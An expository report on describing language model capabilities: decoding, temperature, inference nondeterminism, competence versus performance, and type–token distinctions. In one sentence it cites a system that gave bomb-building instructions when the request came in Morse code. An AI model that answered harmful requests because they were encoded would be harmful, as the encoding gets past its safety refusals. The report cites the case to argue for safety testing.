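# Describing what a language model can do: idealised competence or sampled behaviour

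## What a language model computes and what it outputs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the program gives high probability to the piece of text that comes next. Chatbots and coding assistants are language models with other software around them.

Companies, researchers and governments test language models to find out whether they can, for example, translate a contract, repair a program or help someone build a weapon. People usually call such an ability a capability, and they describe a model's capabilities in two ways. One is by idealised competence, the ability a model would show under ideal conditions. The other is by sampled behaviour, which is what the model does, and how often, across outputs actually drawn from it. The two descriptions can differ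 for the same weights, so one reader may take a score of 30% as evidence of an ability and another may take it as a record of frequent failure. This can happen because the weights alone do not produce text.

### From weights to probabilities

A language model works on units called text tokens, which are often fragments of words. This report uses the full term because philosophers use "token" in a different sense. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts a model's vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand text tokens. A tokenizer splits the input into these units. The network then condenses the text so far, called the context, into a list of a few thousand numbers and compares it with a similar list stored for each text token in the vocabulary. The comparison gives each candidate text token a score, called a logit.

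Scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. An operation called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

P(candidate) = exp(score of candidate) ÷ sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary

Suppose the context is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary holds only three candidates, with invented scores of 1.79 for Sydney, 1.10 for Canberra and 0 for Melbourne. The exponentials of these scores are about 6, 3 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding 5 to all three scores would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

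The network's computation for this step ends with the list of probabilities. Aboulalaâ objects to the popular formula that a language model "predicts the next best word", because choosing a word from that list is a separate decision with its own rules. A high probability means that a continuation is typical of the text the model learned from, not that it is true. For example, many people write that the capital of Australia is Sydney, so a model can give "Sydney" a high probability even though the capital is Canberra.

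### The probability of a whole string

To generate text, the surrounding software picks one token from the list, appends it to the context and runs the network again. It stops when it picks a special token that marks the end of the text, or when the output reaches a length limit.

The same step-by-step probabilities also give a probability for any complete sequence. By the chain rule, the string probability is the product of the next-text-token probabilities, each one computed in the light of everything before it:

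P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". When the model continues a prompt, every factor is also conditional on the prompt. Suppose the next token is "Canberra" with probability 0.3 and "Sydney" with probability 0.6. Suppose also that the end marker has probability 0.9 after "Canberra" and 0.4 after "Sydney", with the rest spread thinly over longer continuations. The complete answer "Canberra" then has string probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and "Sydney" has 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The same weights therefore make Canberra the more likely complete answer even though Sydney is the more likely next token.

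*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) points out that a researcher with access to the output layer can read these probabilities directly, without generating any text. For example, the researcher can feed in "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probability of "is" with that of "are".

The probability of a string shrinks fast as the string gets longer. If the most likely token had probability 0.6 at each of ten steps, the string made of those ten tokens would have a probability of about 0.006, and random sampling would produce it about once in 165 attempts. The probability never reaches zero, however, because an exponential is always positive. A model therefore has some chance of outputting any text its vocabulary can spell, including a correct proof of an unsolved conjecture, so a nonzero chance of an output is not evidence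 that the model has the ability to produce it.

### Decoding

Decoding is the procedure that turns probabilities into an output. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so in the example it always produces Sydney. Random sampling draws from the list in proportion to the probabilities, so it produces Sydney 60% of the time. Aboulalaâ compares random sampling to throwing a dart blindly at a stick cut into pieces, where the length of each piece equals the probability of its candidate.

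Most systems let the user adjust the probabilities before sampling. The most common control is temperature, written T. The software divides every score by T before applying softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their total, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches zero the result approaches greedy decoding, and as T grows the probabilities approach equality.

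| Next text token | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 100% | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| Canberra | 0% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Melbourne | 0% | 2% | 10% | 19% |

The weights are identical in every column. A tester who counted correct answers would report anything from none to a third.

Other rules shorten the list of candidates. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable ones. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p; with p at 0.9, Melbourne drops out of the example and Canberra's share rises to one third. These rules are used because a real vocabulary has a long tail of implausible candidates. In Aboulalaâ's illustration, these candidates together hold 3% of the probability at each step, so over 500 steps it is practically certain that at least one will be drawn. One bad text token can then derail the rest, because the model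 conditions on it. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of these algorithms, calls this weakness of plain sampling incoherence.

According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), greedy decoding works well enough for translation and summarising, where the input largely determines the output, but tends to produce awkward repetition in stories and dialogue. It also considers only the next token at each step. In the example, it chooses Sydney at the first step and so misses Canberra, the more probable complete answer. Beam search, which keeps several partial strings and compares their probabilities, would find Canberra by keeping as few as two.

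None of these settings is neutral, but sampling at T = 1 with no cuts is the only one of these procedures that draws strings with exactly the probabilities the model assigns them. Aboulalaâ therefore recommends it for studying the distribution itself. Deployed chatbots commonly use a cut and a changed temperature, so their users see a different distribution.

Even greedy decoding can give different outputs for the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, 2025) reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Computers round their numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the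 additions, which on a shared server depends on how many other requests are being processed. The resulting difference in the last digits can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks first. When the test was run with routines that add in a fixed order, all 1,000 completions were identical.

### The model and its background conditions

Temperature is one of many things outside a language model's weights. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify the model with its core function, which maps a list of text tokens to a list of scores. They count everything else in a test as a background condition, like the lighting in a room where somebody is tested on spotting a forged vase. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. A later section discusses which parts of a system count as the model.

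The prompt is the most familiar background condition. Somebody has to turn a test item, such as the pair of numbers 23 and 34, into an input, such as "What is 23 + 34?" or the same question after five worked examples. The wording affects the answer, sometimes a good deal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when the request came in Morse code. Nobody had noticed this before the system's release.

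Results also depend on the compute budget. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have improved results over the past year or so by letting models use more computing power when answering, so that they can write out intermediate steps first. The same model can score very differently depending on whether it must answer at once or has room for thousands of tokens of working. Finally, results depend on the harness, the software that manages a model's context, tools and number of attempts during a test. A harness that can run code will correct many arithmetic errors.

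Someone testing a commercial system may not know all of these conditions. Harding and Sharadin list hidden instructions placed before the user's first message, filters on inputs and outputs, and calls to outside search systems that the chat window does not show. A score from such a system reflects both the model's weights and these additions, and an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed.

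### Capability, benchmark score and propensity

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items together with a rule for scoring the answers. Its score is a fact about those items under those conditions. A capability is supposed to reach further, to items nobody has tried yet. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, define it as a hidden property of a system that explains and predicts success across tasks, where having more of it never hurts. They start from a standard formula in the theory of educational testing:

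P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's capability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how steeply the chance of success rises as capability increases relative to difficulty. When θ equals b, the chance of success is one half. A benchmark score depends on the mix of item difficulties, so a model with the same θ can score quite differently on two benchmarks. Harding and Sharadin add that no benchmark measures exactly the ability people care about in use, and that most capabilities of interest have no benchmark.

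A propensity is what a model systematically tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as fact, as an example in its account of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. A stronger propensity is not always better. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a system that likes red and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly, but if the blue pot holds $200, it can have quite a strong preference and still choose correctly. They therefore give each item a lower and an upper limit instead of a single difficulty, and success is likely only when the propensity falls between them.

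The distinction matters because a wrong answer looks the same whatever caused it. In another of their examples, a system may be able to assign staff to tasks well and still do it badly because it favours one gender. A model that refuses a request also scores zero on it, whatever it might have written. For safety testers, a model with a dangerous ability but no inclination to use it differs greatly from one that has both, so *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for assessing both the ability and the inclination.

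### Three right answers in ten

If we ask the example model for the capital of Australia ten times at temperature 1 and it answers "Canberra" three times, can it name the capital?

The model can give the right answer if we describe it by its idealised competence. Its weights make that answer the most probable complete string, so beam search would return it on every attempt, and the seven failures come from random sampling. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a distinction from linguistics to separate competence in this sense, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful manifestation.

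In sampled behaviour, the model names the capital in 30% of attempts with this prompt and at this temperature. The rate falls to about 20% at temperature 0.5 and to zero under greedy decoding. At the original temperature, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, a measure known as pass@k, is about 97%. All these figures are correct, but each depends on the test conditions as well as the weights.

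Harding and Sharadin think that the number of successes needed to show that a model has a capability depends on the capability. A single success at producing hate speech may be cause for concern, but hardly anyone would say that a calculator can add if it got three sums right out of ten.

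## Competence and performance, in people and in machines

A language model that names the right capital three times in ten raises an old problem, because people also fail at things they know how to do. Linguists usually describe such cases using the distinction Chomsky drew in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) between competence, which is what speakers know about their language, and performance, which is what they do with it on a given occasion. Psychologists later used the distinction to compare adults with infants and animals, and researchers now use it to interpret tests of neural networks, which include language models.

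### The ideal speaker-listener

Chomsky held that a theory of language describes an imaginary person, the ideal speaker-listener, who lives in a community where everybody speaks in exactly the same way and who knows its language perfectly. This person has unlimited memory, never loses concentration and never makes a slip of the tongue. Real speech is full of false starts, broken rules and sentences that change direction halfway through, so a recording does not directly show what the speaker knows. Linguists, like children learning the language, have to infer the speaker's rules from such evidence.

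Memory limits are the clearest example of what the idealisation removes. Take the sentence "The key is brass." English lets a speaker add a clause to say which key: "The key that the guest dropped is brass." It also lets the speaker add another clause of the same kind to say which guest:

> The key that the guest that the porter greeted dropped is brass.

Most readers get confused here, although the second addition follows the same rule as the first. With a pencil, they can still work out that the porter greeted the guest, the guest dropped the key and the key is brass. Chomsky used a sentence with the same structure to distinguish grammaticality from acceptability. A sentence is grammatical if the rules of the language assign it a structure and an interpretation. It is acceptable if people find it natural and understand it immediately, without pencil and paper. Both properties come in degrees,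 and the nested sentence is high in grammaticality but low in acceptability.

The same facts can be put in a sentence that is easy to follow: "The porter greeted the guest that dropped the key that is brass." It too has two relative clauses, so the number of clauses cannot be what makes the nested version difficult. The reader can deal with each clause of the easy sentence as it comes, but in the nested version has to keep the key, the guest and the porter in mind until their three verbs arrive in reverse order. Chomsky could cite a mathematical result that repeated nesting eventually exceeds the memory of an ideal sentence-analysing device whose memory is fixed. The same device can handle chains of any length, whether they branch like the easy sentence or the other way, as in "my friend's brother's father's uncle".

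Chomsky argued that no rule of grammar could capture this limit. Capping how often a speaker may apply one rule would not work, because nesting several different constructions, each used once, can be just as hard to follow. He also thought that a theory of language needs rules that can apply repeatedly, because speakers can understand indefinitely many new sentences. A list of observed sentences, however long, does not provide such rules.

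His other reason was that nobody could explain performance without first describing competence. The memory explanation works only if we already know how the sentence is nested. That knowledge may even reveal how memory is organised. A relative clause inside another relative clause seems to be harder to understand than nested phrases of different kinds, and a device would have this weakness if it could not start a procedure while already running the same one.

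Speakers cannot report this knowledge. They follow rules they have never heard of and may describe their own rules wrongly. Chomsky also warned that a grammar is not an account of how a speaker builds a sentence in real time, but he expected a good account of that process to include the grammar.

### A network that behaves as if it held rules

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, applied the distinction to neural networks and gave up this last expectation. Connectionism is the study of the mind using such networks. A network consists of simple units, each with a number called its activation, which is computed from the activations of the units connected to it. A positive connection between two units works as a soft constraint that if one is active, the other should be too. The constraint is soft because the other connections can together outweigh it.

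His example is a small network that answers questions about one simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a particular resistance increases. It represents each change only as up, down or the same. Its designers built in the physics instead of having the network learn it from examples.

Ohm's law states that the voltage across a resistor equals the current multiplied by the resistance. For directions of change alone, the law allows these results for the voltage:

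| | Resistance down | Resistance same | Resistance up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current down | down | down | any |
| Current same | down | same | up |
| Current up | any | up | up |

Three quantities, each with three possible directions of change, give 27 combinations, and Ohm's law allows 13 of them. The activations of the network's feature units represent the directions of change, and a second group of units, called knowledge atoms, represents the allowed combinations. The law is spread over many atoms rather than stored in any one unit.

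1. The question fixes some of the feature units, for example those for "this resistance goes up". The remaining feature units will hold the answer.
2. The units recompute their activations hundreds of times. An atom tends to become active when the feature units match its combination, and an active atom pushes the feature units towards that combination.
3. Chance affects each change. A setting called the computational temperature controls how much, and it falls to zero as the computation goes on. (The sampling temperature of a language model plays a similar role, but normally stays fixed while the model writes.)
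4. Parts of the network settle one after another, and each fixes a part of the answer. The order is essentially the one in which a conventional program would derive those parts by applying the laws one at a time.
5. Once the whole network has settled, the remaining feature units show the answer.

Smolensky gave every possible state of the network a number, its harmony, which measures how well the state satisfies all the constraints together. States that obey every law of the circuit have the highest harmony, and the computation is a partly random search for one of them. If the question is well posed, exactly one of these states is compatible with it, and the network will provably reach that state if it has unlimited time. Its answers then match those of a program with Ohm's law written into it.

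The resemblance ends when the network has too little time or the question is incomplete or contradictory. With less time, the network is more likely to stop at a wrong answer. If the only information given is that the current through a resistor rose and its resistance fell, the table allows any change in the voltage, and the network settles on one of the possibilities. If the question contradicts itself, the network ends in a state that satisfies as many of the laws as it can, whereas a program that reasons strictly from rules might deduce anything.

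The laws of the circuit are therefore a correct theory of the network's competence, although they appear nowhere in its mechanism. The soft constraints are the theory of its performance, and they account for its mistakes as well as its right answers. McCarthy (1987) noted that this did not seem to be the linguists' distinction, and that Smolensky was describing performance at two levels. He had a point, since Chomsky's speaker uses the grammar, while the network does not use the circuit laws. But Smolensky's version fits language models better, because nobody writes a grammar into them, and a claim that a model has mastered a rule may mean only that its behaviour approaches the rule as conditions improve. However, the circuit network's designers knew the laws and could prove what it would do with unlimited time, and there is no such proof for a model trained on text.

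### Fair comparisons between people and machines

By 2020, image classifiers could match people at naming objects in many photographs, yet one labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough. Many researchers took such errors as proof that machines process images quite differently from people. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) replied that psychologists would not accept this kind of inference from a baby's errors.

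Babies drop their favourite toys as if they did not know about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore had them watch puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The babies stared longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them. They had failed to show what they knew about gravity when handling toys because that also required hand control that they lacked.

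Firestone proposed three ways of making comparisons with machines equally fair, each taken from an existing experiment. One is to give the machine human limits. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a classifier label a cat as a dog. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still fool classifiers when they received the picture through a model of the human retina. The successful changes gave the cat doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly also took it for a dog.

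Another way is to put people under the machine's limits. Classifiers had confidently labelled some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but a classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list. Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, and their choices matched the machines' more often than chance.

The third way is to fit the task to each participant. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but they suddenly fail when the piece is below a certain size. Classifiers had seemed to get worse gradually when tested on pieces chosen to suit people. Funke and colleagues chose pieces to suit the classifiers instead and found the same sudden drop.

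According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers still disagree over whether people and models should take identical tests or tests adjusted to how each of them works. Identical tests are easier to defend as impartial, but the example of the babies shows that the same test can measure different things in different groups.

### Competence without "knowledge"

Firestone defined competence as a system's underlying knowledge, but many people would deny that a language model knows anything. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoided this dispute by defining performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For addition, the standard is the correct sum, and the definitions apply equally to a child,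 a calculator and a language model.

In the published version, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) replaced "ideal conditions" with "fair testing conditions" because ideal conditions might include luck. If "yes" happened to be the right answer to every question in a test, a model that nearly always produced "yes" would do very well. Under the new wording, conditions are fair when the mechanisms behind the competence can work without interference from auxiliary factors, which a later section explains.

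Competence and good performance can each occur without the other, which psychologists call a double dissociation. A student may pass a test by cheating, or know the material but panic and fail. A program that stored the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 would need only 10,000 entries. It would score 100% on a test of two-digit addition but could not answer 123 + 45. The model from the previous section shows competence without good performance, because it always answers "Sydney" under greedy decoding although "Canberra" is its most probable complete answer.

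Neither a high score nor a low score is therefore conclusive evidence about competence. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models look for tricks behind a success but accept a failure as a lack of competence. Some suspicion of successes is justified, because models train on enormous amounts of text that may include the test questions, but that is no reason to trust failures more.

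### Can any failure be excused?

If a test can understate an ability, a model's defenders can explain away any bad result. They can blame the prompt, the compute budget or the strangeness of the question, and switch to another excuse when one fails. A claim of competence that is compatible with every possible result cannot be tested.

The objection is correct about claims that leave the ideal conditions vague. It does not apply to an excuse that names a particular obstacle, because researchers can remove the obstacle and see what happens. The babies passed once the test no longer depended on their hands. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers never learn to speak, possibly because of the shape of their vocal tract. To remove that obstacle, researchers taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases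 but never acquired the grammar. Firestone concludes that in this case the competence itself is probably missing.

Firestone reached a similar verdict about machines. Kim and colleagues had trained nine image classifiers on simple drawings. The networks could learn whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone ruled out two explanations for the gap between people and machines. Human limits could not explain it, because people did better, and a restricted choice of labels could not explain it, because people and machines had the same two labels. He took the difference to be real. His conclusion applies only to those networks and that training, not to the larger systems that came later.

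Millière and Rathkopf describe a comparison by Lakretz and colleagues, who found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. To test whether this explained the gap, Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, and the models then did as well as the people or better, even on deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples probably revealed a skill the models already had by showing them what the task was, since a few sentences can hardly teach English agreement from nothing.

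A success under fair conditions can establish a competence, but no number of failures rules it out for good, because an obstacle nobody has thought of yet may explain them. The case that the competence is absent does become stronger each time testers remove a plausible obstacle and the failure persists.

### Which limits are noise?

Attributing an error to an obstacle, even in a way that can be tested, assumes that the obstacle is separate from the ability. Chomsky had independent grounds for separating memory from grammatical knowledge, because memory limits affect mental arithmetic as much as the use of sentences, and writing things down helps with both. He could also use native speakers' judgements about clear cases as the standard for any proposed test of grammatical knowledge.

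A language model offers neither of these supports. The same weights produce its right and wrong answers, and nothing in its training marks some answers as following a rule and others as slips. Suppose a model adds short numbers correctly and long ones badly. One observer may describe it as competent at addition but subject to a limit, and another as competent only at short sums. Both descriptions fit the scores. Knowing the correct sums lets us identify the errors, but not decide whether they reflect a lack of competence or a limit on performance.

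Millière and Rathkopf reply with a causal test, under which a failure does not count against a competence if it is caused by parts of the system that play no role in the system's successes. They cite small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Nanda and colleagues found that such a network could already contain a general method while memorised answers still spoiled its results on new sums. Its results improved when it later lost those answers. The general method is a separate mechanism that researchers can isolate and examine, and this is the reply to the objection that the network merely has a fragile competence.

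This is a good answer where somebody has found the mechanism. Elsewhere the definition risks being circular, because it defines competence as whatever the system can do under fair conditions, and fair conditions as those that exclude whatever is not part of the competence. For most abilities of large models, the line between the ability and its limits is therefore a hypothesis about the model's internal workings that scores alone do not settle.

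Some limits lie outside the network and are easier to deal with. A tester can remove errors due to random sampling by changing the decoding method. This is one reason some researchers look for competence in a model's string probabilities instead of its outputs. A small compute budget is another such limit. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that must answer at once to a student doing sums without pen and paper. If the tester records the decoding method and the budget, anyone who disagrees with those choices can repeat the test with different ones.

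### Is there anything behind usage?

A more radical objection is that there is nothing to idealise. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, defends the views of the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who held that a language is everything people say and write in it. On this view, grammar is a summary that linguists make afterwards. They record frequent patterns as rules and rare ones as exceptions, and the two differ only in degree.

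The history of Latin numerals gives this view some support. In classical Latin, the word for eighteen meant "two from twenty", while the word for seventeen joined seven and ten. Almost all the languages that grew out of Latin dropped the subtraction, so the Italian word, *diciotto*, means "ten and eight". On Mańczak's account, rules change in this way because an error that becomes frequent enough turns into the new norm, without an ideal speaker to decide which uses are errors.

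Borchmann also argues that linguists should prove their analyses by using them to produce language, just as chemists know that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen because they can make water from them. Mańczak complained that Chomsky's followers had never written a complete grammar of any actual language that could do this. Borchmann thinks language models vindicate Mańczak, because they learn from frequencies in text and write fluently.

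The nested sentence about the key is a problem for this position. Sentences of that shape and random strings of English words are both extremely rare, so counting how often each occurs gives little reason to separate them. A reader with a pencil, however, can interpret the sentence but not the random string. Borchmann could reply that modern models do more than count, a point he stresses. They represent words in a way that captures similarity, so they can extend known patterns to new sentences by analogy, which older programs based on word counts could not do.

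But this answer brings back the notion of competence, which the objection was meant to remove. Existing texts do not determine how to treat a sentence that nobody has written. That depends on how a system generalises from the texts, and two systems trained on the same texts may generalise differently. Asking what each system would do with new sentences, and under which conditions, is already asking about competence.

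The objection is also weaker outside language. Usage may determine what counts as good English, but it does not determine the sum of two numbers or the capital of Australia, which is Canberra no matter how many texts say Sydney. The objection remains a lasting difficulty for grammar, because a standard that changes with usage makes any measure of grammatical competence relative to a time and a community.

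### A competence of its own, or a theory of ours

Borchmann uses the success of language models as evidence against a theory about people. Whether a model has a competence of its own is a different question from whether it is a good theory of human competence. A calculator can add, but it is almost no help in explaining how children learn to do sums. Firestone draws a related distinction between whether a machine is like people and whether it is intelligent.

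Lampinen's result bears differently on these questions. The models' success with deeply nested sentences is evidence that they have some grammatical competence of their own, but it also makes them poor models of human performance, because people get lost in such sentences. They have a different weakness as theories of human competence. Chomsky wanted a grammar's rules to be so explicit that nothing depended on the reader's intelligence, but billions of weights may produce the right judgements about sentences without giving a linguist any explicit rule to check.

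Language models may be more useful for studying how people acquire a language. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes that researchers can control what a model learns from, which they could hardly do with a child. Chomsky had argued that children need an inborn grammar to learn a language. If a network without one learned the nested structure of sentences from about as much language as a child encounters, that would be evidence against his claim. Millière reports such evidence from a growing number of experiments but calls it tentative.

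None of this matters much to somebody who wants to know whether a model can do addition or repair a program. A network may add by a method no person would use, but Millière and Rathkopf argue that it is still competent if the method is general, which depends on how it handles numbers it was not trained on.

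## Types and tokens in neural networks

A claim about competence is general, but the evidence for it consists of particular answers that a particular machine gave at a particular time. Philosophers call general things "types" and their particular instances "tokens". Pieces of performance are not tokens of competence, but the two terms are still useful for language models because they apply at several levels, from single words to whole training runs, and a capability claim means something different at each.

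### Counting words

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the terms "type" and "token" in 1906, using the word "the" as his example. A printed page has about twenty of them, and anyone estimating the length of a book counts them as twenty words. In another sense, English has only one word "the", which nobody can see on a page or hear, because it is not a single object or event. Peirce called the one word a type and each of the twenty a token. A type can have properties that none of its tokens has. Liebesman points out in *Types and Tokens* that "the" is the most common word in English, although no single printed "the" is common.

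The line "a rose is a rose is a rose", shortened from one by Gertrude Stein, uses three word types: "a", "rose" and "is". A printed copy of it contains eight word tokens, because "a" and "rose" each appear three times and "is" appears twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier *Types and Tokens*, by Linda Wetzel, explains that the line itself, as opposed to a printed copy, is also a type, so it cannot consist of particular ink marks. Logicians say that it contains eight occurrences of words. "Rose" occurs three times in it, just as the number 1 occurs twice in the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, although there is only one number 1.

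Engineers use "token" for both types and tokens in Peirce's sense. A vocabulary entry is a type, and each occurrence of it in a text that a computer processes is a token. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 text tokens therefore has 100,000 types, while a prompt 500 text tokens long contains 500 occurrences, including repeats. If each word in the rose line has its own vocabulary entry, the line uses three entries and is eight text tokens long.

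Vocabulary entries also differ from words. In an example Miller gives in the encyclopedia article *Types and Tokens*, a reader will recognise "tablle" as a misspelled token of "table". A tokenizer uses the exact characters, so it splits "tablle" into other entries. Conversely, English has two nouns "down", one for soft feathers and one for open high ground. Wetzel counts them as different words, and they have different origins, but a tokenizer does not distinguish them because they are spelled the same.

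### Vocabulary entries and activations

The weights contain a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, for each vocabulary entry. The network looks up the same list every time the entry occurs. Its layers then combine the list with information from the rest of the context, so the resulting activations differ from one occurrence to the next. In the rose line, the first "rose" follows only "a" and the second follows "a rose is a", so the network computes different activations for them from the same embedding.

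The distinction between types and tokens matters for a claim such as "the model can tell the verb *rose* from the flower". The embedding of "rose" is the same in "She rose at six" and "She bought a rose", so it cannot separate the two meanings. The claim must be about how the network computes activations from context, and the activations for any one sentence are a piece of evidence for it. A claim about the embedding, such as that the numbers for "rose" are close to those for "tulip", is more limited, because it describes only what the weights store for the entry wherever it occurs. Failing to find a distinction in the embeddings therefore does not show that the model cannot make it.

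The tokenizer is a further condition, which Harding and Sharadin treat as part of the background even though a model is trained with one particular tokenizer. They mention research in which a model did better when testers split the text in a non-standard way. A model's trouble with an unusual word may therefore come from how the tokenizer split the word, and a claim about the weights should allow for that.

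### Strings and samples

The string "Canberra" is a type, and each time a model outputs it, that output is a new token of the type. A string's probability is a property of the type. The model in the running example gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.27 whether or not anybody asks it for the capital of Australia. A tester who samples ten answers has ten tokens and can count how many are of each type.

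A record of a model's outputs, however long, is not the distribution they were sampled from. Wetzel gives a similar reason for not treating a type as the set of its tokens. Most of the very long sentences that English allows have never been written or spoken. If a type were the set of its tokens, these would all be the same sentence, because each would be the empty set. Likewise, a model can assign very different probabilities to two strings it has never produced.

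A capability claim at this level usually concerns a group of string types that count as the same answer. A tester will normally accept "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". Grouping strings in this way can reverse a result. In the running example, "Canberra" is the most probable exact string, but strings that begin with "Sydney" have a total probability of 0.6, and those that begin with "Canberra" have 0.3. If the longer strings only add detail, as in "Sydney, New South Wales", Sydney is twice as probable an answer as Canberra. The grouping then largely removes the case for saying that the model "really" knows the capital, although the weights and the prompt are unchanged.

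Some philosophers would question whether these outputs are answers. A mark is a token of a word only in relation to a language. The letters c-a-r, for example, spell an English word for a vehicle and a French word for "because". On an influential view, meaningful language also requires a speaker who intends to communicate something, and there are good reasons to think that chatbots have no such intentions. On this view, Anthropic's chatbot Claude does not produce a true sentence when it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain".

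Stone and Stojnić (2026) disagree in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They argue that the output is an English sentence with its ordinary meaning, because human language also depends on social conventions and mechanical processing, and even people sometimes say something other than what they had in mind. They also point out that accusing a chatbot of hallucination assumes that its sentences have meanings, since otherwise they could not be false. They leave open the separate question of whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital.

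A tester can also leave this question open. An answer must be true to be marked correct, but the model does not have to mean it. A tester who sided with the sceptics could still report how often a model outputs a string that readers would take for a correct answer. The score would be the same, although the sceptics would describe the ability differently.

### One function on many machines

A network's weights and its architecture, which is the plan for computing with those weights, together fix the function that Harding and Sharadin call the model. Two computers that use the same weights and network architecture therefore run the same model. Harding and Sharadin think people normally talk about models this way, describing what GPT-4 can do without specifying the chips it runs on. They concede that chips do the computing and that one could also ascribe abilities to a model on specified hardware.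 In the usage they consider normal, however, the function is the type and each run of it on a machine is a token.

The Feynman test showed that runs can disagree even with greedy decoding, and such disagreements can change a test score. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four fairly small models the same questions on 12 set-ups, combining two kinds of graphics chip, two or four chips at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests processed together. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, or nearly three of the competition's 30 problems. On MATH500, a much larger set, the standard deviation was about one point.

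These results come from runs in BF16, a common 16-bit format for storing numbers. BF16 keeps so few digits that the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008. Suppose a computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.008. If it starts from 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each is too small to change the total from 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result. When Yuan and colleagues switched to FP32, the variation on the AIME problems disappeared for this model.

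Errors of this size change the output only where two candidates have nearly equal probabilities. At one point where two runs diverged, the first run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Greedy decoding therefore produced a different word in each run, and all the text that followed had a different context. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because they generate thousands of text tokens and their top two candidates are often close.

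Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to parallel threads that finish in varying order. Thinking Machines, the company that ran the Feynman test, disagrees because a chip multiplying the same numbers repeatedly gets identical results every time. It blames changes in batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. The server would give the same outputs if it received exactly the same requests together, but a user can't control what other people ask. The results of Yuan and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since their set-ups differed in batch size and hardware. The company's fixed-order routines are slower. In one test, an improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally takes 26.

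Random sampling does not avoid the problem either, because the probabilities vary between machines. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the variation is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. The amount of variation was similar across models. A model that usually gives one continuation a probability near 1 will therefore produce steadier results than one that often splits the probability between two continuations.

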